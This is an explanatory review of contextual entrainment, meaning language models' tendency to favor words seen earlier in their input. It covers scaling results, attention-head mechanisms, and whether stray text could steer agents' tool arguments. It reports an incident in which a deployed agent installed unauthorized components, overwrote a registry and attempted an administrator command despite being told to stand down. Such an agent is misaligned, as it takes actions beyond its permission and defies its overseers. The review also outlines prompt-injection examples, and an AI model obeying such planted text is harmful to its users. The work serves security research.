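# Irrelevant Context as an Attack Surface for Language-Model Agents: Causes, Measurement and Risk

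## Contextual entrainment and the text an agent reads

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that every language model they tested gave a word more probability if it had appeared earlier in the input, whether or not it was relevant. They named this tendency contextual entrainment. In one of their prompts, the word "Promotion", chosen at random from a collection of English texts, comes before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The correct next word is "orange", but "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer than it would be if it weren't in the prompt.

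Mentioning an irrelevant word in the prompt makes a model more likely to output it, though often not by enough to change the answer. Such words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention can multiply that by 10 to 100. But some added text does change the answer. Niu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, ranked "Asia" above "Europe" when "Japan is in Asia" came before a question about Greece's continent.

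The effect could matter for security because language models now also work as agents, calling tools and acting on the results. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than its user, some of whom may be hostile.

### Tokens, logits and odds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Writing $\ell(t)$ for the logit of token $t$:

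$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell(t)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell(v)}}$$

The software around the model picks a next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Engineers who build agents use "context" to mean everything the model receives before it produces a token, but in entrainment experiments it usually means only the text that the researcher adds before a question. Below, "added context" means the researcher's text and "context" means the whole input.

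The kind of model tested also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, which is why many test questions are unfinished sentences. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on requests and good responses to them. Agents generally run on instruction-tuned models, but much of the evidence for entrainment comes from base models. Niu and colleagues tested both kinds and found entrainment in both.

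Two quantities describe what added context does. Let $q$ be the query and $c$ the added context. The gold token $g$ is the one that correctly answers the query, and the distractor $d$ is the wrong token that the added context contains. The entrainment shift is the distractor's logit with the added context minus its logit without it:

$$\Delta_d = \ell(d \mid c, q) - \ell(d \mid q)$$

A positive value means that the mention raised the distractor's score. Whether the distractor now threatens the right answer depends on the gold-distractor gap:

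$$G = \ell(g \mid c, q) - \ell(d \mid c, q)$$

The gap $G$ determines the odds between the two answers. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator, leaving $p(g)/p(d) = e^{G}$. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, call this gap the margin and prefer it to a difference in probabilities because a shift of probability to an unrelated third token does not by itself change it.

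Some invented numbers show how differently the two quantities can behave. Suppose the gold token has a logit of 8 and the distractor a logit of −2. The gap is 10, and the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer. If added context raises only the distractor's logit, by 2, the gap falls to 8 and the odds are still about 3,000 to 1. Now suppose the initial gap is only 1, with odds of 2.7 to 1. The same shift changes the gap to −1, and the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer. An entrainment shift is therefore of little use for predicting errors unless the initial gap is also known.

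Added context can also shift the gold token by some amount $\Delta_g$, so the gap changes by $\Delta_g - \Delta_d$. A passage that raises both tokens equally produces a positive entrainment shift but does not change the odds between them.

### Four kinds of added context

Experiments on entrainment vary how closely the added context relates to the query. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models are influenced less by false statements and more by arbitrary words. The paper illustrates the four types of context with the query "The capital of Germany is", for which the gold token is always "Berlin".

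| Type | Added context | Distractor | Relation to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | A false statement |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | A true statement of the same kind about another subject |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals | A true statement on an unrelated subject |
| Random | Telescope. | Telescope | A single arbitrary word |

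Studies differ on whether a counterfactual context should be about the subject of the query. Kukreja and colleagues make a false claim about the country named in the query. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, similarly insert "Tokyo is part of France" before asking which country Tokyo is in. Niu and colleagues instead use falsehoods about a different subject. In one of their examples, the added context places Germany's capital in Moscow, and the query then asks for the capital of Nigeria. They did this to separate their experiment from research on "knowledge conflict", where the input contradicts what the model learned in training about the subject of the query.

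A model that answers "Munich" after reading that Munich is the capital of Germany has used apparent evidence, while a model that answers "Moscow" for Nigeria had none to use. Results for "counterfactual context" from the two designs therefore reflect different mixtures of accepting a claim and repeating a word, and they cannot be compared directly. Zheng and Shi avoid this problem by adding only true facts of the same kind as the query, such as Tokyo being the capital of Japan before a question about China.

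An attacker who wants to avoid notice would be most interested in the irrelevant and random types, because neither contains a claim that a fact-checker could dispute.

### How outside text reaches an agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and the prompt becomes a sequence of tokens. The model then either gives a final reply or requests a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final reply. One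 user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Outside text enters an agent's prompt most directly through tool results. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool to read a project's README file, and the file's contents go straight into the next prompt, so whoever wrote the README has written part of the model's input. The same is true of a customer record, an error message or a calendar entry.

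Many systems search a document collection before the model runs and place the best matches in the prompt, and this search sometimes returns irrelevant passages. Anthropic describes a shift towards agents that hold only references, such as file paths and web links, and load the material when they need it. An agent that loads a web page may also take in its menus, advertisements and comments. The agent also reads file and folder names, which Anthropic recommends as useful signals and which an outsider can sometimes choose.

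Some agents have a stored memory, such as a file of notes that they reread in later sessions, so a string from last week's web page can reappear in today's prompt with no sign of where it came from. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, tested 20 models for lasting effects of planted content. It reports that models tended to correct false facts that contradicted their training, while planted preferences and instructions persisted through all ten turns of the test. The planted content was meaningful, so the finding alone does not show that stray words would persist, but it is a reason to monitor memory as a route for unwanted text.

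Text that enters an agent's context tends to stay there. In Bolin's account, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page from the third tool call is still in the model's input at the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown too long and the harness has replaced it with a shorter version. An attacker's string can therefore be present for many decisions after it arrives, including some the attacker did not foresee.

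An agent's actions are also text. A tool call names a tool and supplies arguments such as a file path, a recipient's address or an account number. The model generates these arguments token by token, from logits through a softmax, just as it generates the answer "Berlin". This is why an effect found with quiz questions might also affect an agent's behavior. But most arguments are several tokens long, and experiments on a single next word don't show what happens to a whole address. Liu and Chu come closer by scoring entire sentences. They compute the log-probability of each token given the earlier ones, and report that including a sentence in the input raises its average per token. Their sentences are statements of fact and opinion, though, not tool arguments.

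### Copying, obeying and believing

An agent must favor tokens in its context to be useful. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 48213. No model has learned that number in training, so the agent has to copy it from the message into the refund tool's argument. If the customer's record also lists order 51907, both numbers may have gained probability from appearing in the context. The agent needs a wide gap between them, which only the meaning of the request can provide. Because following context is generally useful, Zheng and Shi count a case only if the model favors the gold token without the added sentence and the sentence then narrows the gap by at least half a logit.

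Text that lacks the answer can still help a model find it. Niu and colleagues report that when Llama-3.1-8B was given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its leading continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia preceded the prompt, "Spanish" became the top continuation. A filter that removed all text lacking the answer would have removed that helpful sentence.

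Entrainment also differs from the verbatim copying that earlier research found in language models, where a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Entrainment can occur without that repetition, so "Promotion" gains probability after a question about mangoes even though none of the text around its earlier appearance has recurred. If entrainment led an agent to produce the first token of a wrong address, verbatim copying could plausibly supply the rest.

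Prompt injection is the best-known attack on agents. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who inserts instructions into an agent's context, for example through a document or web page that the agent opens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Such attacks are possible because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and predicts the next token from both. What counts as an instruction also depends on the task. Chang and colleagues point to the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below", which is content if the user wants a summary of the document and a legitimate command if the user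 wants the agent to follow the document's instructions.

Entrainment also involves that missing boundary, but it doesn't require an instruction. An address in a page footer can cause it, and a filter that looks for commands won't catch the address because it contains no command.

Persuasion by a false claim is also distinct from entrainment. If a tool result states that a supplier's bank account has changed, and the agent pays the new account, the agent has acted on relevant but false information, much as a human clerk might. Real attacks often combine claims with orders. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and reproduces an email that asks for an employee's details while asserting that the assistant has full authorization to process them. Such an attack works through its meaning,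 so a paraphrase could work as well, whereas pure entrainment depends on the particular string. However, Niu and colleagues found stronger entrainment from false statements than from true ones, so meaning affects the size of the effect even where it is not the cause.

Psychologists also use "entrainment" for brain rhythms that synchronize with a stimulus and for speakers who adopt each other's words. Niu and colleagues say their term is unrelated to either use and describes only patterns in a model's output. For the same reason, any likeness to anchoring, in which a number can influence a person's later judgment, is an analogy and not evidence of a shared cause.

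### The question for an agent's operator

At least one deployed agent has seriously misbehaved after reading text that gave it no orders. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university research system whose lead scientist forwarded a social media thread about a software tool for discussion. The thread did not ask anyone to install anything. Within twelve minutes the agent had installed 107 unauthorized components, overwritten a registry and attempted a command with administrator rights, despite an earlier message telling it to stand down.

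However, the case is poor evidence for entrainment. The thread praised the tool, and the agent had recommended installing it immediately six hours before. The agent also had unrestricted shell access and mistook the scientist's "continué", meant as "keep talking", for approval. Cuadros and Maiga do not claim that the thread alone caused the behavior, and a single incident could not establish that. No attacker was involved, so nobody had chosen the outcome in advance.

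Irrelevant text that makes an agent skip a step or return a vague answer is a reliability problem. It harms the agent's owner but gives an outsider little control. An attacker gains far more if the mistake affects a particular file, package, address or account, and this makes it a security problem. The security question is therefore whether text that contains no instructions and makes no relevant claim can still direct the agent's action to a target the attacker chose.

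## What happens to entrainment as models grow

Published results show that entrainment weakens in larger models for some kinds of text but not for others, so an operator may not be able to fix it by upgrading to a larger model. In two older model families, false statements affected the larger models less, but arbitrary words affected them more. In newer families, the effect of most added sentences declines mildly with size, but those tests used a different score and did not include arbitrary words. Size here means the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, with M for million and B for billion.

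### Five models on the same facts

Niu and colleagues took their questions from LRE, a dataset of more than 10,000 facts sorted into 47 relations, such as countries and their capitals. They kept 15 relations, excluding some that were too obscure for the models to complete, such as superheroes and their archenemies, and some about linguistics or social bias, which had little to do with distraction. They used at most 100,000 context-query pairs per relation.

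Their averages for three kinds of context, in logits, are:

| Model | Shift from related context | Shift from irrelevant context | Shift from a random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.23 | 4.59 | 1.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.08 | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.43 | 4.58 | 4.33 |

The average effect of a mention is positive in every case. In the instruction-tuned Llama, mentioning a random word raised its average probability from about 3.5 in 100,000 to 3.5 in 1,000. This increase is at the top of the 10- to 100-fold range that the researchers give as typical, but the word remained a very unlikely answer.

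Related context also raised the distractor's score, but it often helped the correct answer too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the correct token rose from 0.39 to 0.47 after a related fact, while a random word lowered it from 0.38 to 0.34. The effect varied a lot by subject. For questions about national currencies, a fact about another country's currency raised the correct answer's probability from 0.19 to 0.51. For questions about which continent a landmark is on, a related fact lowered it from 0.36 to 0.28.

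False statements had the strongest effect. Niu and colleagues put either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece, and found that the probability of "Africa" rose more after the false statement than the probability of "Asia" did after the true one.

Niu and colleagues report no differences between larger and smaller models, in the sense that every model showed the effect. But the size of the effect did differ between the two Llama-2 models. From 7B to 13B, the shift from related context fell, while the shifts from irrelevant context and random words rose. Mentioning a random word multiplied its average probability by 13 in the 7B model and by 27 in the 13B model. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and parameter count isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B has a slightly larger random-word shift than Llama-2-13B despite having fewer parameters.

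### Opposite trends in two model families

Kukreja and colleagues measured the effect of size directly. They ran 4,265,204 prompts, a little over a million for each type of context, through seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, a model family from the chip company Cerebras. They then repeated the measurement on six sizes of Pythia, a family built for research on how models change with scale. They used all 47 LRE relations, including those Niu and colleagues had dropped.

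For each type of context they averaged the entrainment shift within each model and fitted a power law to the averages:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

Here $E$ is the average shift, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Taking logarithms gives $\log E = \log a + b \log N$, a straight line with slope $b$. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the shift by $2^{b}$, so the shift shrinks as models grow if $b$ is negative and grows if $b$ is positive.

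| Context | Family | Exponent $b$ | 95% interval | Shift, smallest model | Shift, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Cerebras-GPT | −0.330 | −0.438 to −0.223 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Counterfactual | Pythia | −0.258 | −0.273 to −0.244 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Related | Cerebras-GPT | −0.135 | −0.159 to −0.111 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Related | Pythia | −0.089 | −0.143 to −0.034 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
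| Irrelevant | Cerebras-GPT | +0.091 | +0.052 to +0.130 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Irrelevant | Pythia | +0.078 | +0.050 to +0.106 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | Cerebras-GPT | +0.217 | +0.136 to +0.298 | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| Random | Pythia | +0.156 | +0.091 to +0.222 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

In Cerebras-GPT, each doubling in size cuts the counterfactual shift by about 20% and raises the random-word shift by about 16%. All eight intervals exclude zero, and the trend for each type of context runs in the same direction in both model families.

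Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as four times more resistant to misinformation than the smallest and twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. These are ratios of logit shifts, not of error rates. A shift of $s$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^{s}$ against any token whose logit stays the same. A false statement therefore multiplied the wrong answer's odds by about 16,000 in the 111M model and by 10 in the 13B model, while a random word's odds rose by a factor of 2.3 in the small model and 7.2 in the large one. Even at 13B, the false statement had a slightly larger effect than the random word, and the irrelevant sentence, with a shift of 4.61, had a larger effect than either.

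That last comparison matters for an agent because stray text in a web page or a log file usually comes in sentences. The contexts whose influence grew with model size are all irrelevant to the query. Kukreja and colleagues call irrelevant sentences and random words "non-semantic" and describe both as lacking propositional content, but a sentence like "Dolphins are mammals" does have propositional content.

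Related context also raised the logit of the correct answer (the gold token), and by more in the larger model. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, the distractor's logit rose by 7.06 and the gold token's by only 1.35, so the gold-distractor gap shrank by 5.71. In the 13B model the increases were 3.90 and 3.34, and the gap shrank by just 0.55. Random words reduced the gap more in the larger model, by 2.18 compared with 0.73 in the smallest, while the gold token's logit barely moved at any size. But the larger model started with a much bigger gap, and after the random word its gold token was still ahead by an average of 8.24 logits, compared with 5.54 in the smallest model.

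A change in the shift can come from the distractor's logit without context or from its logit after the mention. In the counterfactual condition in Cerebras-GPT, the false answer's logit without context rises from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest. These figures, from Kukreja and colleagues, seem to conflict with their statement that distractors' logits without context show no consistent pattern across sizes. The rise accounts for about a third of the fall in the counterfactual shift, and a lower logit without context for the random word accounts for half of the rise in the random-word shift. These fractions are rough, because the raw logits of different models don't share a common scale. In Pythia, the random word's logit without context hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase in its shift comes from its logit after the mention.

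### How much weight the fitted curves can bear

The millions of prompts make each model's average precise, but each exponent still comes from a line fitted to only seven models for Cerebras-GPT or six for Pythia. The intervals describe how closely those few points follow the line, and they would be misleading if the true relationship were not a power law.

The Cerebras-GPT results don't look much like the fitted scaling law. The random-word shift is nearly constant from 111M to 590M, at 0.82 to 0.89. It then doubles from 0.87 at 590M to 1.76 at 2.7B, before levelling off at 1.93 for 6.7B and 1.97 for 13B. The fitted law implies growth of about 41% between 2.7B and 13B, but the measured growth is 12%. The irrelevant-context shift stops growing at 2.7B, where it is 4.67, compared with 4.61 at 13B. The counterfactual shift falls steadily only up to 2.7B.

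Pythia follows the law more closely. Its random-word shift rises from 2.25 at 2.8B to 2.78 at 12B, an increase of 24%, compared with the 25% predicted by the fit. The two families' trends therefore differ at the top of the range, which is the part most relevant to larger models. Extending either trend to a model of several hundred billion parameters would be a guess.

The agreement between the families is also less independent than it seems, because both learned from the Pile, an English-language collection drawn from 22 sources, including web pages, books and computer code. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) reports that its models and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, and *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) also gives it as Pythia's training corpus. Kukreja and colleagues nevertheless cite "different training data" as part of their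 argument that the trends reflect something fundamental about the transformer, the architecture behind both families. If some feature of the Pile encourages models to repeat stray words, it would have affected both families.

The models did differ in how much of the Pile they saw. Dey and colleagues gave every Cerebras-GPT model about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 111M model trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the 13B model on 257 billion. Because size and training data rose together, the Cerebras-GPT exponents can't separate their effects. Pythia is the cleaner test because each of its models trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, reports that data order and model architecture were also consistent across sizes.

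Pythia's exponents are closer to zero for all four types of context. This may be because some of the Cerebras-GPT trend came from extra training data rather than size, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Comparing individual models across the families also suggests that training data matters. Pythia's 410M model is smaller than the 590M Cerebras-GPT model but saw 25 times as much text, and its random-word shift is about twice as large (1.68 against 0.87). However, the largest models in the two families had similar amounts of data and still differ (2.78 and 1.97), so the amount of training text cannot fully explain the differences between the families.

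Some of the preprint's Pythia numbers are also inconsistent. For counterfactual context in the 12B model, the preprint lists shifts of 3.34 for the gold token and 2.06 for the distractor, so the gap between them should have widened by 1.28 in favor of the right answer. The gap column instead shows it narrowing by 0.77. This doesn't affect the exponents in the table above, because the distractor shifts match the logits listed beside them.

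Those exponents come from the preprint, whose Pythia models start at 410M. In July 2026 Kukreja and colleagues published the final version in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its abstract gives the Pythia range as 14M to 12B. The added models make the range about 30 times wider and can show whether the trend holds at small sizes, but they add no information about models above 12B.

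Finally, both families date from 2023 and consist of base models, while agents run mostly on instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning seems to help with some kinds of added text. Liu and Chu compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on LRE questions, averaging over three kinds of added sentence. The base versions lost 25.5, 31.9 and 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the tuned versions lost 15.3, 9.5 and 4.5. But Liu and Chu did not test random words, and the random-word shift in Niu and colleagues' figures is slightly larger for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B than for its base version.

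### Newer models, scored by the sentence

The main evidence on size from more recent models comes from Liu and Chu, who tested 20 models in four families: Llama-2 from 7B to 70B, Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B and Gemma-3 from 1B to 27B. They measured the rise in a repeated sentence's average log-probability per token.

One set of questions came from 16 LRE relations, and the other came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. A language model wrote a supporting and an opposing statement for each of 135 survey items. In the opinion test, a statement about one subject comes before a question about another. For example, a remark about wanting neighbors who share one's language precedes a question about the importance of family.

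Entrainment in the opinion test fell as models grew. For Qwen3, the increase in average log-probability fell from 3.91 at 0.6B to 3.35 at 32B, a drop of only 14% for a 53-fold increase in size. The 32B model still gave each token of the repeated sentence about 29 times its earlier probability, in geometric average. Entrainment also fell with model size for true LRE statements, but rose slightly for false ones.

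Liu and Chu also scored sentences that had not appeared in the prompt, and the added text affected these scores more in larger models. When the prompt included a supporting opinion on one subject, Qwen3's average log-probability for the supporting opinion on the subject it was asked about rose by 0.06 at 0.6B and by 0.27 at 32B. The log-probability of the opposite opinion on the first subject also rose, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of the four families and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up more of a passage's topic and style and depend less on its exact words. If so, a filter that looks for a specific string would miss a larger share of the influence in larger models.

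### Why the results do not line up

For false statements, Kukreja and colleagues found that entrainment falls steeply as models grow, while Liu and Chu found that it rises slightly. Different definitions of "counterfactual" can't explain the disagreement, because both teams used false claims about the query's own subject.

The form of the prompts probably explains some of the disagreement. In the examples from Kukreja and colleagues, the false statement begins with the same words as the query, so the model reads "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is" and must supply the next word. This setup favors verbatim copying, in which a model repeats what followed the same words last time. The counterfactual shift of 9.69 in the smallest model therefore likely reflects both copying a phrase and accepting a claim. A random word doesn't repeat the query's opening, so it differs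 from a false statement in more than meaning, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the two trends.

Liu and Chu avoid that repetition in the query by asking "Which country is Tokyo in?", but they reintroduce it in scoring. To score "Tokyo is part of France", they give the model "Tokyo is part of" and then measure the probability of "France". They also average over every token in the sentence, though only "France" makes it false.

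Liu and Chu's score also has a ceiling, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. Once models are nearly certain to repeat a sentence, any difference between their scores depends on how unlikely the sentence was beforehand. A larger model might well have learned more facts, and so give true statements a higher probability in advance and false ones a lower probability. That alone would make entrainment fall with size for true sentences and rise for false ones, which is the pattern Liu and Chu found. They did not test this explanation. They interpret the pattern as a sign that models resist repeating false statements, and that smaller models resist more.

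The most important disagreement for an attack is about text unrelated to the query. The opinion test comes closest to the irrelevant condition of Kukreja and colleagues because its added statement is about a different subject. The effect shrank with model size in the opinion test, but Kukreja and colleagues found that it grew. The comparison is loose, because an opinion is more related to a question about opinions than a fact about dolphins is to a question about Germany, and because repeating a whole sentence is a different outcome from producing one stray word from it.

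No published study appears to have repeated the measurement for arbitrary words across several sizes of a current model family. The finding rests on the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models, with some support from the two Llama-2 models that Niu and colleagues tested. In *ENTRAP-VL*, Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026) present a 1,500-item dataset for testing entrainment in models that read both images and text. The dataset includes unrelated contexts, but they deliberately report no results for any model.

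## Why larger models might resist falsehoods and copy noise

No experiment has yet shown why false statements affected the larger Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models less while arbitrary words affected them more. There are four main possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Stored knowledge may counteract the copying of a falsehood but not of an arbitrary word. A word that has just appeared may simply be a good guess for what comes next. Larger models may spread their logits more widely, which would inflate every shift. In Cerebras-GPT, the larger models also trained on more text, which may explain the difference. These explanations have different consequences for an operator. If copying arbitrary words makes a model better at predicting ordinary text, further scaling is unlikely to stop the copying. If the growing shift only reflects a wider logit scale, it may never change an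 answer.

### Copying against stored knowledge

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger tendency to copy from the context regardless of meaning, but also a stronger tendency to suppress text that conflicts with what they learned in training, which they call semantic filtering. After "The capital of Germany is Munich", both processes act on "Munich", and filtering increasingly outweighs copying as models get larger. The word "telescope" contains no claim that could conflict with what the model learned, so only copying acts on it and the shift grows with model size. They offer this as an interpretation and did not look inside the models for either process.

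Related context is hard to reconcile with this explanation. "The capital of France is Paris" is true and conflicts with nothing, yet its effect also fell with model size. The filter would have to detect that Paris answers a different question, which means testing for relevance rather than truth. But a relevance filter should work even better on an unrelated word like "Telescope". The explanation might still hold if the filter acts only on words that could plausibly answer the question.

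Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a later paper from an overlapping team. They studied attention heads, the components that copy information to each position in the text from earlier positions, in proportion to the weights they assign to those positions. The heads that retrieve answers from helpful context gave high weight to words of the expected type, such as cities in a question about capitals, and little weight to unrelated filler. Rival answers may therefore compete in one part of the model while stray words reach the output by another route. The largest model they tested had about 8B parameters, so their results don't show whether the filtering strengthens with model size.

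On at least one task, stored knowledge overrides the input more often in larger models. In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6B to 90B parameters to compress passages into a short series of vectors, from which a second model reconstructs the text. They then compressed passages containing deliberate factual errors and asked about the altered facts. In one of their examples, a white strawberry became a red one. At 16-fold compression, the passage's version of the fact survived 73% of the time with a 3B Llama compressor and 55% of the time with a 90B one.

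However, compression discards detail, and a model that has to fill gaps will rely on what it learned in training. Guo and colleagues also found that larger compressors paraphrased more than smaller ones, which tended to keep the original wording. The two-process explanation requires the opposite, that larger models copy more, although reconstructing a passage is a very different task from answering a question after a stray word.

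The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 for tasks on which larger models do worse, produced a similar result. One of its 11 winning tasks asked for a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues ran all 11 tasks on models of up to 540B parameters. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell up to a certain size and then recovered. The entrainment trends were measured only up to 13B parameters, so they could also reverse in larger models.

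Research on learning from examples in the prompt partly conflicts with this. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models given examples with wrong labels did almost as well as models given correct ones, which suggested that the labels mattered little. Jerry Wei and colleagues showed in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) that the labels' effect depends on model size. When they swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in the examples, small models kept to the usual meanings, while the largest models followed the swap. Larger models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

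Kukreja and colleagues cite that 2023 study as support for the idea that copying increases with model size. But swapped labels are also a kind of falsehood, and the larger models followed them more. One possible reason is that several consistent examples define a task, while a single false sentence does not. If so, the resistance to falsehoods that Kukreja and colleagues measured may not hold when an attacker repeats a falsehood many times. Shi and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason why size might increase distraction in a theoretical paper, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*. In simplified transformers, the larger models used more features of the prompt, including unhelpful ones, which made them more sensitive to noise.

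Invented facts would test the two-process explanation. No model has stored knowledge about the capital of an imaginary country, so nothing should counteract a statement about it, and the statement's effect should grow with model size, as a random word's does. Among real facts, the effect of a false statement should shrink most where the larger model answers confidently without added context. A wider logit scale or a larger training set gives no reason to expect these differences.

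### Induction heads and copying without a cue

Researchers already understand one form of copying in some detail. It occurs when a sequence repeats, and it involves attention heads in two layers. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer copies in the identity of the preceding token. That position now carries the information "preceded by A".
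2. At the second A, a head in a later layer gives high weight to positions marked "preceded by A".
3. The weight falls on B, so the later head copies B's identity to the current position.
4. This raises B's logit, and B becomes a likely next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The repeated sequence doesn't have to mean anything. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a model whose context contains "Category 40 ids node struction" predicts "struction" after a second "Category 40 ids node".

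Entrainment doesn't need a repeated token as a cue. To test this, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues removed the earlier matching token from their prompts but kept the word to be copied, its position and the end of the prompt the same. Copying weakened but did not disappear. They call the remaining copying parroting, and they found that the same attention heads can contribute to both parroting and copying with the cue.

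In another test, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues held a head's weights fixed and replaced the information it read from one word with information from another. The head's output moved towards the replacement word. The output of these heads therefore depends on which word is present, a property an attacker would need to aim at a particular target. When the added text is a whole sentence, some heads copy several of its words at once, in proportion to the weight each receives.

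The distinction suggests another explanation for the scaling result. Because the false statements begin like the query, they trigger both induction and parroting, while a random word triggers only parroting. If the two kinds of copying change differently with size, the opposite trends could arise even if models don't use stored knowledge to filter out falsehoods. Rewording the false statement as "Munich is Germany's capital" would remove most of the match with the query's opening words. If the reworded statement's effect still fell with size, induction could not be the main reason for the decline.

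### Switching heads off

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible for entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination, so they gave each head an on/off switch and learned the settings by gradient descent. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which an on/off switch doesn't allow. They therefore gave each head an adjustable score, added random noise to it, and set the switch according to whether the result passed a threshold. When computing the adjustments, they treated the threshold as a smooth curve.

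Training adjusted the scores to widen the gold-distractor gap, with a penalty on the number of heads switched off. Switching a head off, which researchers call masking, removes its contribution to the model's computation without changing any of the model's parameters.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. On prompts not used in the search, turning those heads off moved the distractor's average rank among all possible next tokens from 37.5 to 1,289.6, compared with 1,756.7 when there was no added context. One prompt included the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow before a question about Nigeria's capital. Turning the heads off moved "Berlin" from second to 53rd in the model's ranking and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th.

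The gold token's average rank was 1.00 with and without the mask, so masking changed the scores on this test set but had essentially no errors to correct. The average gap fell from 10.76 without added context to 7.69 with it, and masking then raised it to 13.20, which is more than undoing the distraction would require. A search that favors heads whose removal widens the gap may therefore select some that have little to do with copying.

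Repeated searches find different but overlapping sets of heads. When Niu and colleagues ran the search for capitals five more times, they got sets of 60 to 96 heads. Any two sets shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that other heads can take over when some are turned off, so no single set is the complete mechanism.

Niu and colleagues also concluded that the heads are specific to a type of question, because different relations gave different sets, ranging from 30 to 110 heads. But their results show considerable overlap in function. Switching off the 36 heads for capitals widened the gap on all 14 other relations. For a country's largest city, it widened the gap almost as much as switching off that relation's own heads did.

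Two later studies found a shared core of heads. Zheng and Shi selected 80 heads in the same model for each of 19 relations, and another 80 from a mixture of relations. On average, the mixture's set shared 32.8 heads with each relation's set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They also report that 75 of the mixture's 80 heads appeared in at least one relation's set, but this is weaker evidence because, with 19 sets of that size, chance alone would produce about 63.

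Liu and Chu trained masks for 16 relations in each of six models and kept the heads that at least half of the masks had turned off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's total. Adding a sentence multiplied the probability of each of its tokens by a geometric average of about 7.5 without masking and about 3 with the shared heads off. On a logarithmic scale, the effect fell from 2.02 to 1.11, a little under half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the effect at 2.01.

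Accuracy on questions without added context fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the base models, and the base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points. Masks trained for a single relation removed nearly all of the entrainment but lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on average.

Added text can also do harm without promoting a distractor. The gold token's logit often falls after an unrelated sentence, and *The Intrusion Pathway* traces part of this loss to a separate set of heads. These heads shift some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text, which weakens their support for the right answer. None of the 20 heads most strongly linked to this loss belonged to the set that promotes distractors. Blocking about ten such heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting material, averaged over four benchmarks.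 An entrainment shift measures only how much the distractor is promoted, so it would miss this harm.

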